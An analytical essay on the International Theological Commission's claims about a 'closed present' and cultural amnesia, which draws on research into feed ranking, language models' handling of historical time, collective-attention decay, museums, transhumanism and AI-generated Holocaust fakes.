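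In that essay Metz compared the new taste for history to ordering from a menu, where people pick the parts of the past they like without any obligation to it. The periods are contemporary in a sense, since all the dishes are available on the same evening. But his main concern was moral. *Razón anamnética, sufrimiento ajeno y teodicea*, a survey of his work by Ruz, Rosolino and Schickendantz (2008), opens with a passage in which he fears a "culture of amnesia" where time supposedly heals all wounds. Putting all periods side by side might even help counter that amnesia, because an old injustice would no longer look safely distant.

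Italian sociologists have also written of a postmodern "culture of the present" that leads to a *spazializzazione* of time, which is very close to the Commission's wording. Most likely, Bergson supplied the word, Jameson gave it its postmodern sense, and the Commission encountered it in Italian. But the phrase was common enough by then that it may have had no single source.

German writers had applied the idea to computers long before 2026. In *Computer als Medium der Tradierung*, lecture notes on computers and tradition, Reck (2000) treated memory as an axis of time and located the computer's limit there. He also wrote of the "dominance of presence" in a digital world society. Porombka observed in *Ankunft im Unverdraengten* that people using a network don't notice how far a document has travelled, so everything they can call up seems somehow close. He meant distance in space, and the Commission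 makes the same point about distance in time.

"Contemporaneity" is even harder to define. In *Defining Contemporaneity*, Smith (2015) surveyed attempts to think about it, from Augustine's to a New York Times columnist's, and concluded that its structure "continues to elude definition". The Commission adds "indefinite", which makes the concept no easier to test. It helps to ask how particular kinds of software handle dates.

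### Hiding the past and flattening it

Suppose a program has two items to show someone. One is a day old and has a relevance of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other is ten years old and has a relevance of 0.9. If the program ranks by relevance alone, the old item comes first.

Many feeds also lower an item's score as it ages. One simple way is to give items a half-life. With a half-life of seven days, the program multiplies an item's relevance by 2^(−d/7), where d is the item's age in days, so its score halves every week.

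| Item | Relevance | Score with a seven-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| One day old | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Ten years old | 0.9 | less than 10⁻¹⁵⁶ |

The old item's score has more than 150 zeros after the decimal point, so practically anything posted this year will beat it. Even a perfectly relevant item would lose to the day-old one once it was a little over six days old. The two items in the table would tie only if the half-life were about seventeen years. Real feeds use different formulas, but some are just as severe. In the ranking code that Reddit published for years, being twelve and a half hours newer counted as much as having ten times the votes.

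A search index that ignores dates can put a ten-year-old article directly above yesterday's. Both results look the same, so the reader may not notice that ten years separate them. *Le tecnologie digitali e i futuri perduti*, an Italian article on social networks as archives, describes a similar effect with personal data. Because the networks keep everything people post, the past continually overlaps the present until nobody can tell them apart.

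Paragraph 68 contains both complaints. The Commission first says that experience has shrunk to "the fleeting moment", which fits the feed, and then that technology makes all times contemporary, which fits the undated index. It treats these as one process, but they have opposite effects, and correcting one can worsen the other. Lengthening the half-life would bring more of the past into a feed and give people more chances to mistake it for news.

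Both effects depend on choices that people can change. In 2011 Google said that a change favouring fresh results would affect about 35 per cent of searches, so engineers can make a search engine behave more like a feed. The Guardian found that readers were sharing years-old articles as if they were new, and in 2019 it began to display the age of old articles more prominently, including on the pictures that appear with them on social media. Putting a date on a picture is a simple way to help readers tell periods apart.

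Seeing periods side by side also has advantages. The French writer André Malraux argued in the 1940s that photography had created an "imaginary museum", in which anyone could compare a Romanesque carving with a Khmer one. He thought this changed how people saw both, and mostly welcomed it. In 2020, people who had never thought about the influenza of 1918 read newspapers from that year online to see how their city had coped. The two pandemics appeared next to each other on the screen, and readers were interested because they knew a century lay between them.

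### Testing language models on history

Language models mix periods together more thoroughly than an index does. An index keeps each document whole, so a reader can open it and look for a date. A language model learns from texts of many periods, usually without their dates, and stores what it learns in the same set of numbers.

*Set the Clock* (Bowen Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured one result of this with about 20,000 questions whose answers change over time, such as who holds a particular office, and the right answer for each year from 2000 to 2023. The model Llama 2 had learned from text up to 2022, but when a question gave no date, it mostly answered as if the year were about 2019. The paper calls this "temporal chaos". Training the model to answer for a chosen year reduced the problem considerably, so the model had kept more information about time than its earlier answers suggested.

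To test models on the more distant past, Jakob Hauser and colleagues (2024) built Hist-LLM, a set of questions based on Seshat, a database in which scholars record facts about some 600 past societies. A typical question is whether a society had a certain thing at a certain time, with four possible answers, such as "present" or "inferred absent". GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the seven models, scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. One of its mistakes was to date scale armour in Egypt some 1,500 years too early. The researchers suspected that models extrapolate from what they have read most about, and so apply a fact about one well-known empire to others. This kind of mistake is close to what the Commission means by moving different times into one space.

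HistBench, a harder test from 2025 by Jiahao Qiu and colleagues, has 414 questions, many of which require reading manuscripts, images or obscure languages. GPT-4o with web search got 18.6 per cent right, and a system that gave the same model specialised tools got 27.5 per cent. Much stronger models have since replaced both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, so these scores reflect the state of AI in 2024 and 2025. Better models will put the scale armour in the right century, but it is less clear that knowing more facts will make them sound like someone who lived then.

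In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens gave a present-day model examples of prose from an earlier period and asked it to continue in that style. The results did not match the period. When they trained the model further on old prose, its output fooled an automated judge but not human readers. They tentatively concluded that a model may have to be trained on period text from the start.

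Companies can also add present-day attitudes on purpose. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini system from generating pictures of people after it had produced images of racially diverse German soldiers of 1943. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where a range was plainly wrong. Such a rule is reasonable for a picture of a doctor in 2024, but Gemini also applied it to an army with a murderous racial policy.

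### Models that stop in 1913

Daniel Göttlich and colleagues took the approach that Underwood and colleagues suggested. In a project called *History LLMs* (2025), they trained a family of models from scratch on dated historical text. Each model's training text ends in a different year: 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946. The 1913 model's text contains nothing about the First World War. A user can tell a modern model to answer as if the war had not happened, but it was trained on thousands of books written by people who knew about the war, and the researchers argue that this hindsight still affects its answers.

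Hayk Grigorian, a student in Pennsylvania, did something similar on a much smaller scale, training a model on texts published in London between 1800 and 1875. He gave it the opening "It was the year of our Lord 1834", and it continued with protests in the streets and a mention of Lord Palmerston. Grigorian looked it up and found that there had been protests in London that year, and that Palmerston was foreign secretary. Economists have built models limited to text from before a given date for a more practical reason. If they test a trading strategy on the markets of 2007 with a model trained on text about the crash of 2008, the strategy will look much better than it was.

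These models are evidence against the Commission's explanation of how different periods become contemporary. They calculate probabilities over stored data like other language models, yet they keep the periods apart. The flattening must therefore come from mixing text from all dates and discarding the dates, which developers do because a general-purpose model needs as much text as they can find. The 1913 model could even help people recover the sense that the past was once a present with an open future, as the Commission wants. A student who asks it about the prospects for peace in Europe gets an answer formed without knowledge of the First World War.

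That answer is still not a reliable guide to what people thought in 1913. The model learned from published texts that libraries later scanned, so it has much more from newspaper editors than from miners or servants, and almost nothing from people who could not write. Misdated books and reprints with modern prefaces can also add later knowledge to the training data. The models also reproduce the racism and antisemitism of their sources, which is why Göttlich and colleagues planned to limit access to the models.

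## A present cut off from past and future

The International Theological Commission fears that people today are losing both their memory of the past and their expectation of a future. In paragraph 68 of "Quo vadis, humanitas?", it writes of "a reduction of experience to the fleeting moment" and "an ambiguous focus on the present".

"Quo vadis, humanitas?" does not explain what is ambiguous about this focus on the present. But paragraph 65 credits the present with a "mysterious and indelible value", so the document can hardly object to people paying attention to what is in front of them. A mother watching her shy daughter in a school play is absorbed in the present. The evening matters to her because she remembers the year when the girl would not speak to strangers, and wonders what the girl will dare to do next. A stranger who comes across a clip of the play, between a recipe and a football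 goal, sees only a child saying four lines, in a present closed off from her past and future.

### Does a future depend on a past?

The Commission holds that a present without knowledge of the past has no future either. Studies of amnesia give this some support in the case of individuals. The Canadian psychologist Endel Tulving studied a man known as K.C., who lost all memory of his own experiences after a motorcycle accident in 1981, though he still knew many facts. When Tulving asked what he would do the next day, K.C. said his mind was blank, as it was when he tried to recall the day before. In 2007 Demis Hassabis and colleagues asked five people with amnesia to imagine scenes such as lying on a tropical beach, and four produced little more than disconnected fragments.

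The claim is harder to defend for a whole people. The French revolutionaries introduced a new calendar in 1793 because they wanted to break with the past, and few people have expected more from the future. The Commission could answer that the revolutionaries knew the past well and had rejected it, whereas people in a closed present don't know enough about the past to reject it.

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck offered two terms for this problem in a 1976 essay. The "space of experience" is the past that people carry with them, from their own lives and from what others have told them. The "horizon of expectation" is the future they hope for, fear or plan. For most European peasants before the eighteenth century, the two nearly coincided. A son expected to plough as his father had, barring war or the Last Judgement. Between about 1750 and 1850, people increasingly expected the future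 to differ from the past, and they began to talk about progress. Hidas (2017) writes in *Present Times Concerning Things Past* that history lost its role as a teacher because people could no longer use the past to judge what to expect.

In Koselleck's account, loosening their ties to the past led Europeans to expect more from the future, the opposite of what the Commission's sentence implies. The sentence makes more sense as a description of what came later. If people first stopped learning from the past and then stopped believing in progress, they would have neither the past nor a hoped-for future to guide them.

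### Hegel's bad infinity

The Commission adds that without an end, or goal, time becomes a "bad infinity". It takes the term from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel without citing him. In his *Science of Logic* (1812–16), Hegel described an endless series in which each finite thing gives way to another finite thing. The series repeats the finite without ever getting beyond it.

One of Hegel's examples comes from arithmetic. Written as a decimal, 2/7 is 0.285714285714..., and the digits never stop. However many digits someone writes down, the number is still slightly too small, while the fraction 2/7 gives the whole value. Hegel considered the endless decimal a bad infinity and thought the fraction came closer to a true one.

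A reader can finish a printed newspaper, but a social media feed loads more items whenever the reader gets near the bottom, so nobody finishes it. Koselleck told a Soviet joke about a similarly unreachable goal. Khrushchev announces that communism is already on the horizon, and a listener looks up "horizon" and finds that it is an imaginary line that moves away as one approaches it.

Yet many worthwhile activities have no final goal. People garden, keep up friendships and do science without expecting to finish, and they don't find this pointless. The problem with the feed seems to be that its items don't build on one another, whereas a garden in its twentieth year depends on the nineteen before it. This would be a better complaint than endlessness, and it fits the Commission's concern with memory.

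The Commission also accepts Hegel's criticism of the bad infinity but not his solution. Hegel compared the bad infinity to a straight line and the true one to a circle, which is "closed and wholly present". In paragraph 68, the Commission treats a closed present as the problem and looks for the solution in an eternity beyond the series.

### Why "postmodern"?

The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard popularised the word "postmodern" with *The Postmodern Condition* (1979), a report on knowledge in computerised societies commissioned by the universities council of Quebec. He defined the postmodern as incredulity toward "metanarratives", the large stories that modern institutions had used to justify themselves, such as the progress of reason or the liberation of humanity. He also predicted that people would abandon any knowledge they could not translate into computer data. The Commission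 expresses much the same fear in paragraph 46, though it does not cite him.

In paragraph 69, the Commission says that "universal narratives" now interest people less than identities that "weigh light", which is probably what it means by postmodern. Belief in progress or salvation let people see their own lives as part of a larger story, which people who believe in neither now lack. If so, the closed present has a cause that has little to do with mobile phones, because two world wars had given Europeans reason to doubt progress long before people had them.

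The Commission isn't consistent about the word. In paragraph 70 it writes "(post)modern", which leaves open whether the forgetting began about fifty years ago or about two hundred and fifty. Its evidence on the pace of history suggests the longer period. In paragraph 66 it says that historical processes are accelerating, and cites paragraph 5 of *Gaudium et spes*, in which the Second Vatican Council said in 1965 that history was moving so fast that individuals could hardly keep up.

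The Commission leaves out a sentence from the same paragraph of *Gaudium et spes*, in which the Council said that the human mind was extending its command over the past through historical knowledge and over the future through forecasting and planning. The bishops of 1965 saw people gaining this command while history was speeding up, so speed alone cannot explain why the Commission now sees people losing both past and future.

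### A present that shrinks and grows

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa explained in *Social Acceleration* (2005) how speed might have this effect. Faster technology ought to give people more free time, but they use the time saved to do more. If an email takes half as long to write as a letter and people write four times as many, they spend twice as long on correspondence.

Rosa also thinks that society is changing faster. Following the philosopher Hermann Lübbe, he treats the present as the period in which people can still rely on past experience to know what to expect, and this period gets shorter as change speeds up. A blacksmith's advice to his grandson might have stayed useful for fifty years, while a web designer's might last only five. Rosa thinks the result can be a frantic standstill, in which everything changes but without any direction.

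In note 70, the Commission cites Zygmunt Bauman under two Italian titles, the first of which is a translation of *Consuming Life* (2007). In that book he described "pointillist" time, named after the painters who built pictures out of dots. Each moment is a separate point that promises a fresh start, unconnected to the moments before and after it. Bauman argued that a consumer economy depends on people experiencing time this way, because it sells more when they throw things away and begin again.

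In *Regimes of Historicity* (2003), the French historian François Hartog argued that Europeans looked to the past for models until about 1789 and to the future for meaning until about 1989. Since then, he thinks, they have measured everything by the present, which has absorbed the past and the future. He calls this presentism. In his account, people still think about the future, but they see it as a threat, for example of climate disaster, and try to insure the present against it. He adds that people experience presentism differently depending on their circumstances. A consultant with a full diary may enjoy the fast pace, while someone on day-to-day contracts cannot make plans at all.

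Fredric Jameson saw the loss of historical memory as the main symptom. In *Whatever Happened to History?*, Maeding quotes his judgement that contemporary society has begun to live "in a perpetual present" and is losing the capacity to retain its own past. Jameson suggested that the news media contribute to this loss by pushing recent events into the past as quickly as possible. His view is close to the Commission's "cultural amnesia", but he was writing in the early 1980s about television and newspapers.

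Rosa describes a shrinking present and Hartog a growing one, but they are measuring different things. Rosa measures how long experience stays useful. A phone from 2020 is already old, and experience with it is a poor guide to the next one. Hartog measures how much of the past counts as current, which grows when a song from 1985 plays next to one from this week. Both can be true of the same teenager at the same time. The Commission's "fleeting moment" resembles Rosa's present, and its claim that technology makes all times contemporary resembles Hartog's.

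These writers also disagree with the Commission about causes, and none of them saw computers as the main cause. Jameson blamed a stage of capitalism, Bauman the consumer economy, Rosa a society that must keep accelerating to stay stable, and Hartog the collapse of faith in the future.

### What digital culture adds

Jameson's diagnosis predates the web, and the other three appeared between 2003 and 2007, when social media were new. Maeding doubts that the medium is the root cause of the weakening of history, but argues that the internet's immediacy and lack of visible order make a developed sense of history harder to sustain.

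The clearest addition is software that measures attention and responds to it. A television editor in 1982 had to guess what viewers wanted, whereas a recommendation system records what each person watches and adjusts the next item within seconds. *Social Physics* (2026), an overview of research on collective behaviour, describes a vicious circle in which providers compete for limited attention and so shorten the time people spend together on any one subject. It adds that recommendation algorithms often intensify patterns that predate them by optimising for short-term engagement.

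Digital culture can also bring history so close that it stops looking like history. Maeding's example is @ichbinsophiescholl, an Instagram series that two German public broadcasters started in 2021 about Sophie Scholl, a student whom the Nazis executed in 1943. It presented the last ten months of her life as if she had been posting from her own phone, and followers sent her encouragement. Critics complained that the series mixed invention with fact and let Germans imagine themselves on the side of the resistance, which very few of their grandparents had joined.

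Families who follow the Passover liturgy also imagine themselves inside a past event, so that cannot be the fault in itself. But they know that they are remembering, and the meal ends with a hope for the future. A follower who saw Scholl's posts among those of living friends had fewer reminders that the events took place in 1942, not 2021. Still, some followers had probably never thought about her before.

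### How fast printed years fade

Whether people are forgetting faster is partly a question of measurement. In *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books*, Michel, Shen and colleagues (2011) counted how often books scanned by Google mentioned particular years. National Geographic's *The cultural genome* quotes their finding that books seldom mentioned "1951" until just before that year, mentioned it very often for about three years, and then mentioned it half as often within the next fifteen years.

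According to the Harvard Gazette's *Cultural genome* (2010), mentions of "1880" took 32 years to fall by half, while mentions of "1973" took only ten. The newspaper reported that humanity was forgetting its past faster every year, and the Long Now Foundation's *Presentism in Google Books* described the result as "a developing 'presentism'". If so, the web had no part in it, because those ten years ended in 1983, before the web existed.

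Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, found a more mundane explanation. Most of the scanned books came from university libraries, and a growing share of them were scientific as the twentieth century went on. Scientists put years in their citations and mostly cite recent work. Mentions of each successive year reached a higher peak in the general collection, but not in a collection restricted to fiction. Pechenick and colleagues concluded that the data cast "strong doubt" on the idea that the culture as a whole forgets faster.

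A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose ordinary authors mention a year 100 times at its peak, and their mentions halve every thirty years. Scientists then add another 100 mentions at the peak, all of which disappear within ten years. After ten years the total has fallen from 200 to about 79, less than half, although ordinary authors are forgetting no faster than before. Pechenick and colleagues compared the height of the peaks but did not report how fast mentions faded in fiction, so some of the acceleration may be real.

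Another weakness of the collection is that it holds one copy of each book, however many people read it, so the frequency of a name is a poor measure of how much people thought about it. Upton Sinclair wrote eleven novels about a character called Lanny Budd, and in the fiction collection "Lanny" appears more often than "Hitler" during most of the Second World War.

The answer from newspapers is different. In *Your Two Weeks of Fame and Your Grandmother's*, Cook, Das Sarma and colleagues (2012) searched a collection of more than 60 million articles for personal names and measured how long people stayed in the news between 1895 and 2010. One of their measures was the longest period with no seven-day gap between mentions of a name. For Marilyn Monroe, that period ran from February 1952 to November 1961.

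They expected fame to get shorter over time, but found that it did so only in the early twentieth century, perhaps because of the telegraph and telephone. From 1940 on, the typical person's time in the news stayed the same, and that of the most famous grew slightly longer. Satellites, cable news and the early web made no visible difference.

### Shorter bursts of attention

The best evidence for acceleration comes from the years after that study ended. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) examined the fifty most popular hashtags on Twitter in every hour from 2013 to 2016. That gives 438,000 hourly places a year. In 2013, 25,031 different hashtags filled them, for an average of 17.5 hours each. In 2016, 36,703 hashtags filled them, for an average of 11.9 hours each. Hashtags peaked at about the same popularity as before, but they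 rose and fell more steeply.

The study found similar changes in film ticket sales, phrases in books, Google searches and Reddit comments, but the change was negligible for Wikipedia and for scientific citations. These exceptions matter for the Commission's argument. Attention sped up where people follow what others are talking about and hardly at all where they consult stored knowledge, as they do on Wikipedia, yet the Commission puts most of the blame on stored data in paragraph 68.

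Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explained the acceleration with a model in which topics compete for attention the way species compete for food. People imitate one another, so a new topic grows quickly. Then they get bored, and another topic takes its place. When the researchers raised only the rate at which people produce and consume content, the model reproduced the steeper peaks.

Collective attention can shorten without anyone becoming less able to concentrate. If a town's only cinema goes from one new film a week to three, people will talk about each film for less time, even if they watch just as closely. The researchers distinguish collective attention from the individual attention that psychologists study. *Social Physics* blurs the two when it says that algorithms shorten "attention spans".

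The newspaper study and the Twitter study can both be right. Cook and colleagues generally ignored patterns shorter than a few days, so they would not have noticed a drop from 17.5 hours to 11.9. People may switch topics more often within a day while staying interested in the same public figures for years.

### Two speeds of forgetting

Other researchers have studied the shape of forgetting over decades. In 2019 Cristian Candia and colleagues proposed that it has two phases. They took up a distinction by the Egyptologist Jan Assmann between communicative memory, which people keep alive by talking, and cultural memory, which they keep in records. Their formula for the attention that a song, film or scientific paper still receives after t years is

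S(t) = N / (p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + r·e^(−qt)]

Here N is the initial attention, p is the rate at which attention fades from conversation, r is the rate at which it passes from conversation into records, and q is the much slower rate at which it fades from records.

With N = 1, p = 0.75, r = 0.10 and q = 0.05, attention S falls by about half in the first year and by 89 per cent over five years, to 0.11. Over the next five years it falls only to 0.08, because by then almost all the remaining attention comes through records.

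The formula fitted data on papers, patents, songs, films and athletes better than the older formulas Candia and colleagues tried. They estimated that the first phase lasts about 5.6 years for music and 20 to 30 years for biographies. The result is curious given the Commission's contrast between living memories and retrievable data, because in this model people can return to something they no longer talk about if somebody recorded it.

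However, Candia and colleagues inferred the two kinds of memory from the curve, without studying any conversations. Later studies suggest that the turning point depends on how often attention is measured. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) tracked daily mentions of 2,362 people after they died. The burst of interest fell below a steady background level after 14 days in the news and 18 on Twitter. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) used daily Wikipedia views of disasters, attacks and famous deaths, and found the turning point after 10 or 11 days.

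Assmann thought communicative memory lasted about eighty years, as long as grandparents can tell their grandchildren what they lived through. Studies have found a turning point after either years or days, depending on which unit they measured in. At least the turning points found after days come too early to mark the end of living memory.

The formula alone also doesn't show whether forgetting has sped up. *The rising of collective forgetting* (2020) applied it to physicists and inventors of different periods and found that they forget faster as the literature grows. They have also become more selective about what they remember long term. When a field publishes ten times as many papers, its researchers have to neglect most of them, and those papers may deserve to be neglected.

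Research from 2025 and 2026 has produced more models than new measurements. *Collective attention under digital exposure* (2026) models a population's sustained attention as a balance between recovery and digital stimulation, and notes that the evidence points mostly to gradual change rather than sudden collapse. *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* (2025) suggests using the two-phase curve to measure how search engines built on language models affect collective memory. It adds that these search engines may favour widely accepted accounts of events and push minority ones aside.

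### What attention data leave out

Hashtag counts cannot detect historical consciousness. At eleven o'clock on 11 November, people in Britain stand silent for two minutes to remember the war dead. In attention data, this would look like an extremely short burst. It has value as memory because people return to it every year, and because of what they think about during the silence.

A better way to test whether people are closed off in the present is to see whether current events lead them back to earlier ones. Ruth García-Gavilanes and colleagues did this for air crashes in "The memory remains" (2017). When a plane crashed, Wikipedia readers also looked up older crashes, and on average the extra views of those older crashes together exceeded the views of the new one. Links between articles made this easy. The readers may only have been curious, but they were plainly not confined to the present,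 and a digital archive helped them reach the past.

The attention data support the narrower claim that popular topics on some platforms replaced one another faster in the 2010s. This could weaken historical consciousness if people never return to a topic and have no other chance to connect it with anything. Surveys can measure whether people know the history of their own country, but that knowledge is different from both historical consciousness and the speed at which topics change.

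### More museums than ever

The growth in the number of museums is evidence against the idea that people have lost interest in the past. UNESCO estimated that there were about 22,000 museums in 1975 and about 95,000 in 2020. Better counting explains some of the increase, but not most of it. Anniversaries, memorials and television histories have multiplied as well. The music critic Simon Reynolds, whom Maeding quotes, thinks no earlier society was "so obsessed with the cultural artifacts of its own immediate past".

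Hartog knows all this and considers it a symptom. He thinks people who live in an uncertain present hoard the past because they no longer feel connected to it, as Nora said of the French and their sites of memory. He also observes that people now commemorate events almost while they are happening. On 11 September 2001, for example, the attacks were already becoming history on live television. The obsession with the *recent* past that Reynolds describes fits this reading, since a band that reunites after fifteen years recalls a time close to the present.

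If museums closed, Hartog could say that people had forgotten the past, and when they open, he can say that people are anxious about having forgotten it. Because his theory fits both outcomes, neither supports it. The Commission's version has the same problem if it explains museum openings the same way.

The solution is to define in advance what healthy memory would look like. In the Japanese village of Aneyoshi, survivors of the 1933 tsunami put up a stone telling their descendants not to build homes below it. The villagers obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped below their houses. Other places on that coast had similar stones, but people built below them. Researchers could count the towns that proudly preserve their stones but still allow building below them. By this standard, those towns would be living in a closed present.

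By this standard, a museum is evidence of living memory if it affects what people do afterwards. Some museums do this, while others mainly make money from visitors. The growing number of museums therefore doesn't refute the Commission, but the Commission can't dismiss that growth either, because it never looked at how people use museums.

### A movement absorbed in the future

Transhumanism, one of the document's two main targets, is hard to reconcile with the idea of a closed present. In paragraph 54, the Commission says that transhumanists and posthumanists are preparing for "a new, unprecedented phase in human history". They think about the future more than almost anyone else. In Koselleck's terms, their horizon of expectation has moved as far as possible from their experience, which makes them late heirs of the Enlightenment rather than typical postmoderns.

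The Commission treats transhumanism and the habit of scrolling through feeds as effects of one technological culture, so it needs a better answer than that they involve different groups, even though most people who scroll through a feed have never heard of transhumanism. Paragraph 70 provides one. There the Commission criticises people for whom the only important thing is to advance, "even without a specific goal". They take from the past a "minimal memory" that spurs them to go further, and they desire no destination. On this view, transhumanists have many years ahead of them but no idea what those years are for.

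The passage begins with people who are resigned to their weakness and have no great hopes, and they do not sound like people who expect to defeat death. The part about going further fits transhumanists better. It also connects with the bad infinity, because extending a life that lacks a purpose would not give it one. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would eventually become unbearably boring, because a person with a definite character would exhaust everything that mattered to them.

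Transhumanists can reasonably reply that ending Alzheimer's disease is a specific goal, and that people eradicated smallpox without first settling the ultimate purpose of human life. People who live longer would also have more time to work out what their lives are for. Some transhumanists leave the distant future open because they think the people who live in it should choose its goals. This position may be mistaken, but it comes from deliberation rather than forgetfulness.

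Transhumanism need not neglect the past, either. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian who died in 1903, is often named as a forerunner. He thought humanity's common task was to use science to bring every dead ancestor back to life. He considered this a debt that children owed to their parents, and he objected to progress as most people understood it because each generation enjoyed itself at the expense of those who had died. His plan was hopeless with the science of his day, but it had a goal and started from the memory of the dead.

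## Other causes of forgetting, and the falsified past

Most of the causes of forgetting in paragraphs 69 to 71 of "Quo vadis, humanitas?" could exist without computers. Paragraph 69 comes closest to discussing technology. In it, the International Theological Commission writes that people have lost control of the world to "gigantic bureaucracies overloaded with information", which rely on systems nobody can govern. People who depend on these systems feel besieged and powerless, so they retreat into small, protected lives.

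Many British sub-postmasters, who run local post offices, had this experience between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, reported losses that had never happened, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved its figures. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had a problem, so they didn't realise that the fault was in a national system. In 2009 former sub-postmasters began to meet and compare their stories. A group of 555 took the Post Office to court and won in 2019. They had needed each other's memories to understand what had happened, but proving it also required the software company's stored error logs.

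The Commission cites Christopher Lasch's *The Minimal Self* as an example of this mentality of survival. The book's Italian edition came out in 1985, before the web existed. The Commission adds a more recent observation, that life in a network of contacts demands "agility, speed and immediate reactions" and leaves little room for reflection. Someone who has to answer many messages quickly is unlikely to ask how a quarrel in them started.

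### Prosperity, science and moving on

In paragraph 70, the Commission lists three reasons for "cultural amnesia", none of which depends on digital technology. The biblical one is prosperity. People who are well off forget God and their history with him, and then neglect the poor. In Deuteronomy, farmers must leave part of the harvest for foreigners, orphans and widows because they remember that they were slaves in Egypt, so a farmer who forgot Egypt would lose that reason to leave the grain.

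Not all of the Commission's biblical references support this. The parable in Luke 12:13–21 does, since a rich man plans bigger barns on the night he dies. (The English text gives the verses as "31-21", evidently a slip.) But in Judges 2:10, the generation after Joshua's doesn't know what God did for Israel because the witnesses have died, not because of wealth. The Commission doesn't list the death of witnesses as a cause of forgetting.

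The Commission also blames the belief that science can solve every problem, heal every wound and so free people "from the pain of memory". In a note to the same paragraph, it quotes paragraph 25 of Pope Francis's *Lumen fidei*, where he describes a culture in which "truth is what works and what makes life easier and more comfortable". People who judge truth this way have little reason to keep memories that make life harder.

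However, medicine can relieve the pain of a memory without erasing the memory. In a trial published in 2018, Alain Brunet and colleagues treated sixty adults with post-traumatic stress disorder. Some took propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure, and the others took a placebo before weekly sessions in which they went over the traumatic event. After six weeks, those on propranolol had improved more, and they still knew what had happened to them. The Commission's worry applies instead to cases where doctors treat a torture victim's distress and nobody asks who the torturers were.

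The remaining reason is resignation, which the Commission describes as an exhortation to "move forward" without knowing where. Spain moved forward after Franco's death in 1975, though it did have a goal. The main parties wanted a stable democracy and largely agreed not to revisit the civil war, a bargain that encouraged forgetting. An amnesty law of 1977 covered the dictatorship's officials as well as its opponents, and tens of thousands of the dead stayed in unmarked graves. Science later helped to undo the forgetting. In 2000 a journalist, Emilio Silva, had one of these graves opened to look for his grandfather, whom a DNA test later identified.

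### One culture for everyone

In paragraph 71, the Commission argues that powerful interests in the global economy promote "a single, mass-produced cultural model" at the expense of weaker cultures, and that people lose "the integral meaning of history" as a result. It cites paragraph 13 of *Fratelli tutti*, Francis's 2020 encyclical, for this argument, and takes the phrase "empty culture, focused on the immediate and lacking a common project" from paragraph 17 of the encyclical.

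Mexico City's Day of the Dead parade is a strange example of this process. The makers of the James Bond film *Spectre* (2015) invented a huge parade for the opening scene, and the next year the city held a real one, partly because tourists would now expect it. A global entertainment company had changed how the city marks its dead, but families went on building altars for their relatives and tending their graves, so the parade did not have to replace the older way of remembering.

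The Commission also criticises populists for closing a people off from outsiders, and individualistic liberals for denying that there is such a thing as a people. A theory of amnesia does not easily explain populism, because populists often talk about the past more than anyone else, though they may remember every defeat their own side suffered and none that it inflicted.

### How much is left for digital culture

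The Commission opens paragraph 68 by calling the changed experience of time one of the first effects of recent technology. In paragraph 71, it mentions the digital world only as the context in which other forces disorient people further. It doesn't say how much the digital world and these other forces each contribute.

Digital culture could speed up forgetting that other causes had already made likely. If so, its share of the effect can't be expressed as a percentage, just as nobody can say that a dropped cigarette caused 40 per cent of a fire in dry grass. This is a weaker claim than the one in paragraph 68, and it is hard to test because researchers would need to compare societies that were alike in wealth, schooling and politics but differed in how much they used the internet.

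The Commission writes in paragraph 70 that forgetting "leaves room for ideological reconstructions of the past", including revisionism and denial, which people use to gain power or justify conflicts. Digital technology has a clearer role here than in causing the forgetting, because people can now spread a false past online whatever made others forget the real one.

### From forgetting to denial

Historians often revise accounts of the past, and they should. For decades a monument at Auschwitz-Birkenau gave the number of dead as four million, a Soviet estimate. The museum's historian Franciszek Piper studied the transports to the camp and concluded that about 1.1 million people had died there. The museum removed the old inscription in 1990. Historians had not based their total of six million murdered Jews on the Soviet figure, so the correction did not reduce it. Holocaust deniers argue that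 the total should have fallen by millions as well, and a reader who doesn't know that it was calculated separately may find the argument persuasive.

The deniers themselves may know a great deal of history. The British writer David Irving had spent years in German archives. After the historian Richard Evans checked the documents cited in Irving's footnotes, a High Court judge found in 2000 that Irving had deliberately misrepresented the evidence. The Commission's mechanism therefore works mainly through the audience, because Irving needed readers who couldn't check what he wrote.

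*AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a report commissioned by UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, distinguishes denial from distortion. Deniers claim that the Holocaust did not happen. People who distort it admit that it happened but excuse or minimize it, for example by understating the number of victims or hiding the role of local collaborators. Distortion is harder to spot because much of a distorted account can be true.

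### Invented victims

In 2025 a Facebook post showed a curly-haired girl on a tricycle and named her as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who had died at Auschwitz. According to CP24's *‘Incredibly offensive’: Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025), there was no such victim, and an AI system had generated the picture. Researchers told the news agency AFP that people, often in South Asia, produce such posts for money. CEDMO, a Central European network that tracks false information online, reported that AFP's fact-checkers also found a series of invented camp violinists, among them "Henek", "Eliezer" and several men called "Eli Weiss".

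Other posts combined real people with invented faces. A Facebook page called "90's History" published an AI-generated image of Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman who died at Auschwitz. PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025) shows it beside the real photograph. The Auschwitz museum complained that the page was copying names, dates and biographical facts from its posts and adding fabricated images. In Australia, spammers posted AI-generated pictures of the late survivor Eddie Jaku's childhood. AAP's *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* found that the spammers labelled some of their pictures as AI content but left many unlabelled.

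These pictures don't fit the Commission's contrast between memory and storage. The generated face of Waterman-de Jong is neither a memory nor a record. Her real photograph is stored data, and without it nobody could show that the generated one is false.

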